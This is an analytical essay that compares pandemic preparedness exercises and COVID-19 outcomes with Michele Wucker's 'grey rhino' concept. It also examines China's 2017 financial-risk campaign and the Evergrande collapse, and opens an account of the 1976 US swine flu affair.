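In October 2016 more than 950 people, from ministers to prison staff, took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of Britain's response to an influenza pandemic. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the published version of the report on the exercise, describes a scenario in which the virus would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise began in the seventh week of the scenario, when the government had ordered a vaccine but had not yet received any.

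The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion exercise in stages from January to August 2019. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals joined the final four days. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes the scenario, in which tourists catch a new strain of avian influenza in China and fly home with it. Doctors find the first American case in Chicago. By the time the exercise begins, 47 days later, forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

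*A World at Risk* (2019), a report by the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, warned of a "very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory disease would kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up the board as an independent body the year before. Its model was the influenza of 1918, which killed as many as 50 million people, or 2.8 per cent of the world's population. In today's population, about four times as large, the same death rate would kill some 200 million. The board's range therefore implies a disease roughly a quarter to two fifths as deadly as that of 1918, presumably because medicine has improved.

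The imagined virus in Event 201 came closest to the real one. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security organised the exercise with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation on October 18, 2019. Fifteen participants from business, government and public health, including the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, spent three and a half hours discussing a pandemic that unfolded in staged news broadcasts. *Event 201* describes a new coronavirus that passes from bats to pigs to people in Brazil. The organisers modelled it largely on SARS, but made it easier for people with mild symptoms to spread. Cases double every week, and after 18 months 65 million people have died.

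| Warning | Imagined disease | Imagined deaths | Medicines available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise Cygnus, October 2016 | Influenza | 200,000–400,000 in the UK | Vaccine ordered but not delivered |
| Crimson Contagion, August 2019 | H7N9 influenza from China | 586,000 in the US | Partly useful vaccine in stock, one working class of antiviral drug |
| *A World at Risk*, September 2019 | Any lethal respiratory disease | 50–80 million worldwide | Very few for diseases other than influenza |
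| Event 201, October 2019 | New coronavirus | 65 million worldwide in 18 months | No vaccine in the first year, a drug that helps patients but hardly slows the spread |

None of these was a forecast. When journalists and others asked in January 2020 whether Event 201 had predicted the outbreak in China, the organisers said it had not. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) states that they had called the scenario fictional at the time, and that their model's inputs did not resemble the new virus. The denial is convincing. Anyone who writes enough scenarios will eventually write one that looks prophetic, and people forget the others. The center's three earlier exercises had used smallpox twice and an invented, engineered virus once.

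Choosing a coronavirus was still sensible, since two dangerous ones had already crossed from animals to people. The organisers were too pessimistic about vaccines. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

The most accurate predictions were about countries' weaknesses rather than the virus. HHS found that the United States could not make enough masks, needles or protective clothing, that the world's factories could not make up the difference, and that other countries would buy whatever was available while the federal government was still looking for money. States did not know which federal office to ask for supplies. School districts closed at different times, which caused confusion. In Britain, local officials doubted that care homes could cope if hospitals discharged patients to them to free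 beds, as English hospitals did in the spring of 2020. Like Taleb's engineer at the bridge, officials could find all these faults without knowing which virus would come.

### What governments did about them

Two of the warnings came too late to act on, so it would be unfair to accuse anyone of ignoring them. The board gave governments until September 2020 to meet its first targets. The recommendations from Event 201 cite a document accessed on December 5, 2019, when the first patients in Wuhan were probably already ill.

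The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's account of earlier warnings is better evidence of neglect. The board reviewed what expert panels had recommended after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014–2016 West African Ebola epidemic, and found that governments had carried out many of the recommendations badly or not at all. Fifty-nine countries had written national plans for health emergencies, but none had fully funded its plan. The board called this a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily while a disease frightens them and forget about it afterwards.

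The United States went through such a cycle in about four years. *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a New York Times investigation republished by Pulse Uganda, traces it from the Ebola epidemic. Christopher Kirchhoff, a White House aide, wrote a report on the lessons of Ebola, and the Obama administration created a pandemic office within the National Security Council in response. In January 2017 outgoing officials ran an influenza exercise for the incoming Trump team. In 2018 John Bolton, then national security adviser, merged the office into another. By 2020 almost all the senior people who had attended the exercise had left the government. The council replied that it still employed full-time pandemic specialists, including an epidemiologist and a virologist.

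Officials had little time to act on the findings of Crimson Contagion before the pandemic. HHS had a draft report in October 2019, marked "not to be disclosed", and Congress heard some of the findings in December. The White House later cited an executive order on influenza vaccines as its response. That order did not address the shortage of masks, and a better influenza vaccine would not protect against a coronavirus.

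In March 2020 President Trump told reporters, "Nobody knew there would be a pandemic or epidemic of this proportion." This was false, because people in his government did know of the danger. His health department had spent much of the previous year on an exercise simulating a pandemic that killed more than half a million Americans, and the City of Chicago (2019) had described the exercise in a public presentation that September. Trump's claim may have been closer to the truth about the people at the top, because the planning took place many layers down in the bureaucracy. For them the danger was one of Aven's unknown knowns. That is a failure of communication inside a government, and a president bears some responsibility for whether such news reaches him.

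British ministers said they had acted on the risk, and never claimed that nobody knew of it. When the findings of Cygnus leaked, BreakingNews.ie's *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* quoted the health secretary, Matt Hancock, as saying that "everything that was appropriate to do was done". In the UK government's *Annex A* (2020), ministers said they had accepted all 22 recommendations and "taken forward" action on each.

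The report on Cygnus concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. It advised the government to consider reviewing its 2011 influenza strategy, which named some organisations that no longer existed. VaccineNation's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry demands fundamental change*, which summarises the Inquiry's findings, says the 2011 strategy was still the only one the government had when the coronavirus arrived, so the government had evidently not finished acting on the recommendation.

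### The wrong pandemic

Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the Inquiry, published her first report in July 2024. *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic* (Ireland, 2024) quotes her conclusion that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials had planned for influenza and almost nothing else. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports her finding that better preparation might have reduced deaths and economic damage.

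A plan for influenza would have served quite well against a coronavirus in some respects, since hospitals need beds, staff and protective clothing in either case. But planners who expect influenza can count on existing antiviral drugs and on factories that make influenza vaccine every year. The participants in Crimson Contagion had both, while doctors in early 2020 had no proven drug or vaccine for COVID-19.

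The choice of influenza also affected whether planners thought they could stop the disease. Influenza symptoms usually appear about two days after infection, so by the time officials trace a patient's contacts, many of them have already infected others. With the original strain of the new coronavirus, symptoms typically took about five days to appear. That left more time for testing, tracing and quarantine, although people without symptoms could also spread the virus. The British government concedes that Cygnus was "not designed to consider other potential pandemics", or to work out how to prevent the disease from spreading widely. Its 950 participants practised coping with an epidemic that was already widespread.

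Influenza was nevertheless a reasonable first choice. *Global health 2050*, an international study of how to reduce premature deaths, counts at least four influenza pandemics between 1918 and COVID-19, against two global coronavirus outbreaks, both far less deadly than COVID-19. The mistake was to keep rehearsing the most likely case when the danger was the whole class of respiratory diseases. Two years after Cygnus, Public Health England (2018) reported on a further exercise, Pica, which tested how family doctors and other local services would cope with a pandemic, again of influenza.

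The international board's September 2019 report, *A World at Risk*, also showed that preparations were concentrated on influenza. WHO could draw on more than 400 million doses of pandemic influenza vaccine, and manufacturers could make an estimated 6.4 billion. The report found very little progress on medicines of any kind for other respiratory diseases. Countries had an agreement for sharing samples of influenza viruses but none for other pathogens.

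Ministers could repeat the error if they took Hallett's phrase as advice to prepare for another coronavirus. Her recommendations avoid this. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, she asked for a much simpler system for all civil emergencies, a nationwide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and a single independent body responsible for preparedness. In the Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), she said another pandemic was certain but did not say which kind.

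### South Korea and the rankings

South Korea had made its own mistakes in 2015, when a man returned from the Middle East with MERS and passed it on in crowded hospitals. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. The government then gave investigators wider powers to trace contacts and allowed laboratories to use new tests in an emergency before full approval. When another traveller brought MERS to the country in 2018, officials contained it. In 2019, before COVID-19 emerged, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board cited this as an example of what political will and money could achieve.

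South Korean regulators approved a first test for the new virus in early February 2020, while the United States was still struggling to test. By the end of that year, fewer than 1,000 South Koreans had died of the disease. Britain, with about 30 per cent more people, had lost more than 70,000. The reforms cannot explain all of the difference, since South Koreans were also used to wearing masks and their only land border is closed. But they are strong evidence that a government could prepare at a tolerable cost without knowing which virus was coming.

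Luck also played a part, because each country had learned from its own most recent outbreak, which was influenza in 2009 for Britain and a coronavirus for South Korea. According to the report on Cygnus, some organisations relied on staff who happened to remember the 2009 outbreak. The British plans would have looked better if an influenza pandemic had struck in 2020. Even so, fast testing and contact tracing, unlike a stock of influenza drugs, can be adapted to many diseases.

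Experts who tried to measure preparedness in advance did not predict these differences. The Global Health Security Index of October 2019 ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries. New Zealand, which lost very few people in the first two years, came 35th. Simply comparing ranks with deaths makes the index look worse than it was, because rich countries have older populations and count their dead more completely. Even so, the top two rankings are hard to regard as a success. An index can record that a country has laboratories and plans, but scoring in advance whether leaders will use them in time is much harder.

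### The closure of the economy

Danco called the closure of small businesses, but not the disease itself, a black swan because job losses had always been more or less independent of one another. One person losing a job in Seattle had little to do with whether another lost theirs in Tampa, and fifty years of unemployment figures seemed to show how bad a week could get. Then roughly three million Americans claimed benefits in one week. By the usual statistics this was a "30-sigma" event, thirty standard deviations from the average, which should practically never happen in the lifetime of the universe. Danco took this as proof that the statistical model was wrong. An order to stay at home closes businesses in Seattle and Tampa on the same day, so the job losses are no longer independent.

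He invited readers to tell him of anyone who had foreseen it. Some people had partly foreseen it. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board listed school and business closures in a footnote on measures other than medicines. Participants in Crimson Contagion dealt with social distancing and working from home. The organisers of Event 201 came closest. They recalled that fear had led to "the closure of customer-facing businesses" in past outbreaks, and warned that many parts of society might need financial support in a severe pandemic. Nobody seems to have worked out what would happen if most of the world took such measures at the same time for months.

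Economic estimates made before COVID-19 were too low. The World Bank had calculated that a pandemic as severe as that of 1918 would cost up to 4.8 per cent of the world's annual output, and a moderate one 2.2 per cent. The International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.3 per cent in 2020, but it shrank by about 3 per cent, a shortfall of about six percentage points. COVID-19 therefore cost more than the World Bank's worst case, while killing a far smaller share of humanity than the influenza of 1918. The closures may well have been a black swan for a restaurant owner or a clerk in an unemployment office, but they were a grey swan for the planners who had named closures as a measure without estimating their effects.

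Experts who took the threat of a pandemic seriously also disagreed on the first big decision, whether to restrict travel. Taleb and his co-authors called for early limits. After Event 201, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners urged governments and airlines to keep travel and trade going even in a severe pandemic, because they feared unjustified border controls and damage to weak economies. A government that foresaw this class of event could know to stock masks and speed up testing, but not whether to close an airport.

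### Was the pandemic highly probable?

Whether the pandemic was highly probable, as a grey rhino must be, depends on the period. If *p* is the chance of a pandemic in one year, the chance of avoiding one is 1 − *p*, and the chance of avoiding one for *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one pandemic is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In a 2021 PNAS paper, Marco Marani and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic about as serious as COVID-19 at roughly 2 per cent a year. A crude count gives a similar figure, since two respiratory pandemics, the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19, each killed more than 10 million people in the century or so up to 2020. A planner in 2019 could have counted only the first, which gives about 1 per cent a year. Influenza pandemics of any severity were more frequent. *Global health 2050* counts four between 1918 and COVID-19, or about 4 per cent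 a year.

| Chance per year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 10 per cent | 18 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 4 per cent | 18 per cent | 34 per cent | 87 per cent |

If the chance of such a pandemic is 2 per cent a year, a minister who expects to stay in office for five years has a nine in ten chance of leaving before one happens. Someone aged 20 will more likely than not see one by the age of 70, and only that person would naturally call the danger highly probable. This probably explains some of the neglect, since the people who decide on the spending have the shorter horizon.

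The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that one pandemic does not affect the odds of the next. Neither assumption is quite right. Travel and contact with animals may be raising the chance, while better surveillance may be lowering it. Researchers also disagree about how much harm to expect. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises a widely used estimate that new diseases kill an average of 3.3 million people a year. Including the 1918 influenza makes that average almost ten times larger, but that pandemic struck before doctors had antibiotics, which can treat the bacterial pneumonia that killed many of its victims. The criticism is fair, but it mainly concerns how deadly the next pandemic will be, whereas the table is about how often pandemics occur.

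John Kay and the economist Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, think that stating any probability for a catastrophic pandemic misleads people. In their book *Radical Uncertainty*, which they finished before anyone had heard of the new coronavirus, they do write that we must expect an epidemic caused by a virus that does not yet exist. But a probability taken from past frequencies assumes that the process behind them stays the same, and with epidemics it does not. The harm depends at least as much on medical knowledge as on the germ. Plague once killed a large part of Europe, and doctors can now cure it easily with antibiotics. Kay and King conclude that we can "talk only in terms of stories."

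Kay and King still see a use for models. In their account of the early AIDS epidemic, WHO built a detailed model from country-by-country population data, but a much simpler model by Robert May and Roy Anderson made gloomier projections that came far closer to what happened. Kay and King recommend using models to find out which facts matter most, such as, in early 2020, whether people without symptoms could spread the virus.

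Event 201 and Cygnus were stories in this sense, since their organisers described a pandemic in detail without saying how likely it was. They show the method's value and also its main weakness, which is that a story has to be about a particular disease. British officials told the influenza story so often that they planned for little else, when using several different stories would have been safer than relying on one good one.

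A finance ministry would also object that it has to compare pandemics with floods and other claims on its budget, and cannot do that with stories alone. But a rough probability is enough for the comparison. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board cites estimates that most countries could reach an acceptable level of preparedness for $1 to $2 per person per year, or about $8 billion to $15 billion worldwide. The World Bank estimates that a severe pandemic would cost $3 trillion. If the chance of one is 2 per cent a year, the average annual loss is $60 billion, and if it is 1 per cent, $30 billion, without counting the value of any lives. Even at $15 billion a year, preparation would pay for itself if it prevented a quarter of the larger loss or half of the smaller one. (The hosts of Event 201 quoted a much higher average loss, $570 billion a year.) The case for spending the money is therefore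 good even if nobody calls a severe pandemic highly probable.

### Was it a grey rhino?

Michele Wucker had no doubt that the pandemic was a grey rhino. She writes on her website that it followed repeated public warnings that people ignored. She also quotes her *Washington Post* article of March 2020, which blamed an "accountability vacuum" in American policy on the willingness to see every crisis as a black swan. In *Was the pandemic a grey rhino or a black swan?*, she calls this attitude "black-swan fatalism" and argues that if nobody can predict an event, people conclude that they can do nothing to prepare for it. Trump's remark is a good example of this excuse. Taleb, however, does not conclude that preparation is impossible, since he recommends robustness.

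The British and American governments, whose records are best known, saw the danger of a pandemic and did some of the preparation, but left the expensive part undone. The charge that people ignored the warnings is therefore too simple for these two governments. Britain kept pandemic influenza at the top of its national list of risks and rehearsed for it with hundreds of people. American officials spent most of 2019 on Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic.

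Whether COVID-19 was a grey rhino also depends on how broadly the danger is defined. An influenza pandemic was more probable, and governments had at least partly prepared for one. They had almost completely neglected coronaviruses, except in countries alarmed by SARS or MERS, but on the evidence available in 2019, a coronavirus pandemic that would kill millions was far from highly probable. COVID-19 is a grey rhino only as an instance of a wider class, deadly respiratory pandemics of any origin, and only over a horizon of decades. The unfunded national plans are good evidence that governments neglected that wider class.

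## China's financial grey rhinos: what happened once the dangers were named

Wucker described the kind of neglect that left national pandemic plans without money, and tried to explain why people neglect dangers they can see and what might get them to act. In 2017 China's leaders adopted her term, applied it to the country's debts and acted against several of the dangers they had named. Four years later the property developer Evergrande, which owed more than $300 billion, defaulted.

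### Wucker's framework

In her Carnegie Council talk, Wucker divided people's response to a grey rhino into five stages: denial, muddling, diagnosing, panic and action. Denial gives people time to absorb a shock, and does harm only if they stay in it. She advises them to ask what obvious problem they are not dealing with, and to keep advisers who will tell them unwelcome things. In the muddling stage, everybody admits the problem but finds reasons to put it off. She accepts that some delay is sensible, since countries in Latin America and eastern Europe that established the rule of law before transforming their economies seem to have done better than those that chose shock therapy. When delay has no such purpose, as is often the case with infrastructure, she wants governments to calculate how much money they would save by spending early.

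Diagnosing means working out how fast the danger is moving, what others have done about similar ones and how far people agree on a solution. Sometimes the thing under threat is obsolete and ought to go. Kodak invented the digital camera but held it back to protect its existing business, which new technology destroyed anyway. In the panic stage, people are at last willing to act but likely to choose badly. Wucker's example is President Herbert Hoover, who took the wrong measures in the Great Depression. She recommends arranging beforehand who will advise and how to decide. Action usually starts with one or two people who may seem slightly crazy, such as a friend of hers who ran 40 marathons in seven weeks to draw attention to water shortages. It spreads as they win over people with influence. The difficulty in all five stages is that people rarely act until the danger is close, although early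 action is cheap and likely to succeed.

Wucker described four types of rhino in an interview with Jaye (2017), *Do "Gray Rhinos" Pose a Greater Threat Than Black Swans?*:

- A charging rhino needs an immediate response.
- A recurring rhino, such as a financial crisis or seasonal influenza, has come before, so people have some idea of how to deal with it.
- A meta-rhino is a structural weakness that makes it harder to deal with other dangers, such as a company board whose members all come from the same background.
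- An unidentified rhino is a problem whose nature is still unclear. In 2017 she put artificial intelligence in this group.

The types overlap because "charging" describes a danger's speed and "recurring" describes its history, so one danger can be both. The unidentified rhino also fits her definition poorly, since a danger that nobody can yet describe is hardly in plain view.

She explains neglect partly by psychology: people filter out bad news, feel helpless, or fear being blamed for a wrong decision. She also points to incentives, such as the quarterly bonuses of the bankers who kept lending to Argentina. In a later interview, she told the Carnegie Council that people at every level of Volkswagen and Takata knew something was badly wrong but misjudged the chance of getting caught and the eventual cost. Advice about bias would not have helped much there, because the people who kept quiet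 often had good personal reasons.

A government usually faces several rhinos at once. Wucker suggests ranking them by speed, likely damage, how easily they can be solved, and whether solving one would ease or worsen the others. She calls dangers that require opposite measures "clashing rhinos". For example, low interest rates feed speculation, but raising them may bring on deflation. She also told Jaye that doing nothing is the worst response to a charging rhino, since even a wrong decision may improve the situation. This advice is hard to reconcile with what she says about panic and Hoover.

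### Predictable surprises and elephants

Critics can fairly object that much of this is old. In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, both then at Harvard Business School, described events that catch people unprepared even though they had all the information needed to anticipate them. They too blamed psychology, organisation and politics, and they advised leaders to recognise such dangers, prioritise them and mobilise support for action. Their main example was the September 11 attack, which Taleb had called a black swan but which they attributed to years of neglected airline security.

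Wucker distinguishes the grey rhino from the elephant in the room, the large problem that nobody mentions. She says inaction is part of the elephant's definition. People assume that nobody will do anything about it, whereas a rhino is moving towards them and they have a choice. She wanted a term that credits those who act and holds the others to account. In an interview with Goldkorn, *Gray rhinos and risk awareness in China and the U.S*, she added that only some people neglect a grey rhino, and that the rest have a huge advantage.

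This answer distinguishes the grey rhino from the elephant in the room, but not from the concept used by Bazerman and Watkins, who also thought that leaders had a choice and applied their term to future dangers such as global warming. Wucker has not been consistent about the difference between the rhino and the elephant. She told Jaye that grey rhinos are things people talk about without doing anything, which is close to the meaning of the elephant in the room. Michael Mainelli, a London consultant, told GARP that he and others had used the term "black elephant" for a cross between a black swan and an elephant in the room, and Wucker describes the grey rhino in almost the same words.

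The remaining claim is practical, that a vivid animal may move people to act where a management term has not. Nick Sanna, who heads an institute for measuring information risk, told GARP that without a formal process for identifying and assessing risks, the grey rhino can become "a nice conceptual exercise". China had officials, regulators and state banks to act on the idea.

### The commentary of July 2017

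Wucker's book came out in China early in 2017 and went into a third printing within three weeks. On July 14 and 15, China's leaders held their five-yearly National Financial Work Conference. In his speech there, published in English as *Serve the Real Economy and Prevent Financial Risks* (Xi, 2025), Xi Jinping presented serving the real economy as the purpose of finance and an essential way to prevent financial risks. *China's National Financial Work Conference raises debt issue to top-priority status* (2017), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, reports that he criticised state-owned firms that survive only on cheap loans and the rapid growth of lending by shadow banks, which operate outside the ordinary banking rules.

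On Monday, July 17, the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, ran a front-page commentary about the conference. It told officials to guard against both black swans and grey rhinos, and said that "all kinds of risk signs cannot be taken lightly" (translation in CNNMoney, 2017). It listed risks from liquidity, credit, shadow banking, abnormal capital-market movements, insurance and property bubbles.

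Share prices fell sharply that day. The Shenzhen Composite, an index with many small companies, lost 4.3 per cent. ChiNext, made up largely of technology companies, lost 5.1 per cent and closed at its lowest since early 2015. Shanghai, where the big state companies are listed, lost only 1.4 per cent. The central bank put a net 140 billion yuan (about $20.6 billion) into the financial system that morning, the most in nearly six weeks.

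Wucker told Jaye that the fall showed how powerful her concept was in China, but the evidence for this is weak. Fox Business' *Xi Jinping's Comments Spook Chinese Stock Markets*, a Dow Jones report from the same day, explains the selloff without mentioning grey rhinos. Investors had spent the weekend reading about Xi's attack on debt and his new committee to coordinate financial regulation. Analysts also pointed to his call for companies to raise more money in the stock and bond markets, which meant more new listings. In the first half of the year, 237 companies had listed, raising nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and some investors complained that this was depressing prices. All of this news reached the market at the same opening as the commentary.

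Ten days later Yang Weimin, a senior official in the party's top economic policy office, gave a more precise list of grey rhinos. According to ICBC's *No Change in China's Deleveraging Course*, they were shadow banking, the property bubble, local government debt, illegal fundraising and the debts of state-owned enterprises, which made up about 60 per cent of all corporate debt. He said authorities should deal with them in order of gravity and urgency, even at some cost to other goals. This approach is fairly close to Wucker's third stage. The state news agency, Xinhua, was calmer. Its *Watch out for 'grey rhino' in jungle of financial risks* (2017) called debt-fuelled investment China's grey rhino but also said the country's financial risks were "generally under control".

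### Tycoons, banks and a speech to officials

Foreign journalists took the rhinos to be companies. China-US Focus (2017) quoted a passage from the *New York Times* about tycoons who had built global conglomerates on cheap loans from state banks. The passage named Anbang, Fosun, HNA and Dalian Wanda. *People's Daily* had not mentioned any company, and Wucker later said that Chinese reporters never asked her about these four.

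The companies still came under real pressure. Goldkorn (2017), in *China to tame 'gray rhinos'*, collected reports that Xi had personally approved a ban on new state bank loans for Wanda's foreign expansion, and that three banks had stopped lending to HNA. Wanda's chairman promised to put his main investments in China. In 2018 the government took control of Anbang, and a court sentenced its former chairman to 18 years in prison for fraud and embezzlement. HNA went into bankruptcy in 2021. None of these failures set off a wider crisis, so the authorities could claim some success on this part of the problem.

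On January 21, 2019, Xi used both terms in a speech to provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School. According to CSIS's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, a translation of the official summary, he asked officials to be on high alert for black swans and to prevent grey rhinos. The verbs fit the definitions quite well. But the major risks he described now covered seven fields: politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and the party itself. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Jinping Warns Against the "Black Swans" and "Gray Rhinos"* read the speech as a warning about a possible popular uprising. Only one sentence dealt with property, and it called for steady progress on a long-term mechanism for a stable housing market. A bank supervisor would have found much less guidance on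 where to look in this list than in Yang's list of 2017, because it also covered matters such as the political education of the young.

### The borrowing limits and Evergrande

The government had begun to restrain the property market in 2017, mostly through tighter rules on mortgages. Within weeks of the *People's Daily* commentary, Evergrande repeated a pledge to borrow less. But by its own accounts, its total liabilities rose from about 1.5 trillion yuan at the end of 2017 to nearly 2 trillion at the end of 2020.

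In August 2020 the central bank and the housing ministry set limits for large developers, soon known as the "three red lines":

| Ratio | Limit |
|---|---|
| Liabilities to assets, leaving out buyers' advance payments | At most 70 per cent |
| Borrowing minus cash, relative to shareholders' equity | At most 100 per cent |
| Cash relative to debt due within a year | At least 100 per cent |

A developer that met all three limits could increase its interest-bearing debt by up to 15 per cent a year. Each limit a developer broke reduced this allowance by five percentage points, so a company that broke all three, as Evergrande did, could not add to its debt.

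Such a rule is dangerous for a company that pays old debts with new ones. Chinese developers also sold most flats before building them and used the buyers' money to keep going. A developer that can no longer borrow has to sell flats quickly and cheaply or stop paying its bills, and Evergrande did both. In the first half of 2021 it cut its borrowing from 717 billion to 572 billion yuan, but what it owed to suppliers and others rose by some 120 billion. It had moved much of its debt from banks and bondholders to builders and suppliers, whose unpaid bills did not count as interest-bearing debt. In August, as MinterEllison's *Evergrande Ordered to be Wound-Up by Court of First Instance* recounts, overdue payments halted construction across mainland China. Potential buyers now had reason to doubt that anyone would finish their flats, and falling sales took away the developers' other source of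 cash.

Evergrande defaulted on its foreign debts in December 2021. In June 2022, a creditor petitioned a Hong Kong court to wind it up, and the company won five adjournments by promising a restructuring plan. At the sixth hearing, on January 29, 2024, Justice Linda Chan ordered its liquidation. Reuters' *HK court orders liquidation of property giant China Evergrande* (2024) quotes her as saying that it was time for the court "to say enough is enough". On August 20, 2026, a court in Shenzhen sentenced the founder, Hui Ka Yan, to life in prison for crimes that included fraud. NPR's *Chinese court sentences founder of property developer Evergrande to life in prison* (2026) puts the fines on two of the group's companies at $2.3 billion, less than 1 per cent of what the group owed.

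The fraud complicates the claim that Evergrande was a danger in plain view. Investigators found that the company had overstated its revenue by roughly $80 billion over 2019 and 2020, partly by booking sales of flats before it had completed them. Public evidence showed that Chinese developers in general owed too much, so a collapse of this kind was foreseeable, but Evergrande had hidden from its creditors how weak it was.

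Experts also disagreed about how probable a crisis was. A post on GW Law's student site notes that commentators had predicted the collapse of Chinese property for more than a decade before "the gray rhino" charged. In November 2017, Song and Xiong argued in *Risks in China's Financial System* that a financial crisis was unlikely in the near future. They pointed out that the government used the financial system as a tool of economic policy, so experience from other countries might not apply. Nothing in the next three years proved them wrong. As with pandemics, calling a crisis "highly probable" is not very informative without a time period.

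### Too late, or too hard?

One explanation of the collapse is that the government waited too long. Michael Pettis, a finance professor in Beijing, had argued for years that China's growth depended on debt. In a post about the 2015 stock market crash on his Carnegie Endowment blog, he wrote that growth would have to fall much further before the government could bring credit under control. On this view, the losses already existed by 2020, as loans that borrowers could not repay and buildings worth less than they had cost, and every year of delay added to them. The government had a reason to delay, because any serious attempt to shrink the property sector would hurt growth and employment. Kenneth Rogoff and Yuanchen Yang estimated in 2020 that property and related industries made up about 29 per cent of China's economy.

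The other explanation is that the limits themselves caused the trouble. Tianlei Huang of the Peterson Institute for International Economics traced the developers' defaults and the long housing slump to the government's tightening of credit. *Identifying 'gray rhinos' key to reducing their risk* (2017), a commentary on the website of SAIF, a Shanghai finance school, had already warned against an "iron fist" that might start a new crisis, though it agreed that the property bubble was a grey rhino known to everyone. It cited June 2015 as a precedent, when regulators cracked down on borrowing outside the brokerage system to buy shares and share prices plunged. It recommended that the government deflate the bubble slowly.

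Both explanations can be partly right. In Taleb's bridge analogy, the debts were the poor foundations and the limits were the truck, except that here the government decided when to send the truck across. The first explanation has better evidence in Evergrande's case. Officials had tried gradual measures for three years while the company kept growing, and a business that can survive only by borrowing more will fail when lenders stop, with or without an official limit. The second explanation is more convincing for the depth of the wider slump. Country Garden, another giant developer, had broken only one of the three limits, but it defaulted in 2023 after two years of falling sales. Buyers had lost confidence in developers as a group, so even a fairly sound balance sheet offered limited protection.

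It is less clear that a gentler policy would have worked. When Wucker told people in Beijing that the flats their parents wanted to buy were far too expensive, they answered that the government would not let anything bad happen. As long as buyers and lenders believe this, a government warning may reassure them, because it shows that somebody is in charge. If the market deflates slowly, they keep believing it and the borrowing continues, but a sudden stop makes them lose that confidence in every developer at once. Wucker calls such conflicting dangers clashing rhinos, but her framework gives no guidance on how fast a government should move. The outcome cannot show which speed would have been best either, since nobody knows how large the crash would have been if officials had waited until 2025, or how much smaller if they had set the limits in 2017.

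### Did the label change the policy?

Wucker sees China as evidence that her concept leads to action, and contrasts it with the United States, where she thinks people talk about everything except what matters. But China had begun to act before *People's Daily* printed the words "grey rhino", which gives some reason to doubt that the concept led to the action. According to Mizuho Bank's *中国における金融リスクの動向*, a Japanese report on China's financial risks, Xi told the Politburo in late October 2016 to concentrate on curbing asset bubbles and preventing financial risks. The government made this a priority for 2017 at the National People's Congress in March, and the Politburo devoted a study session to it in April. The campaign against tycoons had also begun by January 2017, when Xiao Jianhua, the financier in AP's *China jails Canadian tycoon for 13 years for finance crimes*, disappeared from Hong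 Kong.

The label might still have strengthened a policy that was already under way, but China's history alone cannot show this. That would require comparing China with a country that had the same debts and leaders but not the term, and no such country exists. Comparing China with the United States does not help much because the two differ in many other ways, including how quickly the government can order banks to stop lending. Even a survey of many countries could mislead, since governments that adopt a term for neglected dangers are probably the ones already worried about them. Wucker also has an interest in the answer because she founded a consulting firm named after the grey rhino.

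It is easier to believe that the term helped people in China talk about danger than that it influenced government decisions. A friend told Wucker that she had made it culturally acceptable there to discuss frightening things, which people had lacked a tool for doing. Caixin Global's *Finance Should Return to Common Sense, Original Purpose* (2017) observed that the term was entering everyday conversation by November 2017. Officials could use it to prepare the public for unpopular measures. Wucker told Goldkorn that when Beijing calls something a grey rhino, everybody should be careful, because if the rhino doesn't run them over, the Communist Party probably will. A bank or developer that took this advice in 2017 would have learned from the label what the government meant to do next, whether or not the label had influenced the decision.

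## Swine flu in 1976: a warning acted on and a pandemic that did not come

In 1976 the United States government responded to a warning of a deadly influenza pandemic by trying to vaccinate the whole population, but the pandemic never came. The fullest account is *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, wrote it at Harvard for Joseph Califano, who became the secretary responsible for health in January 1977 and wanted lessons for the next time. They relied heavily on interviews with people who already knew the outcome.

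### The soldiers at Fort Dix

In January 1976 recruits began falling ill at Fort Dix, a New Jersey army camp that housed 19,000 people (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*). The state's chief epidemiologist bet the senior army doctor that the illness was influenza, and won when the doctor sent samples to the state laboratory. Some samples contained that winter's ordinary strain, but others had a virus the laboratory could not identify. On February 12 the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta reported that four of the men had swine influenza. One of the four had died after refusing to go to hospital and going on an overnight hike.

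The virus had apparently passed from person to person, which doctors had not seen on this scale since the 1920s. People under 50 probably had no antibodies against it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the strain then circulating, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change. They also believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. The CDC had no particular reason to think the new virus was as deadly, but no laboratory test could rule that out.

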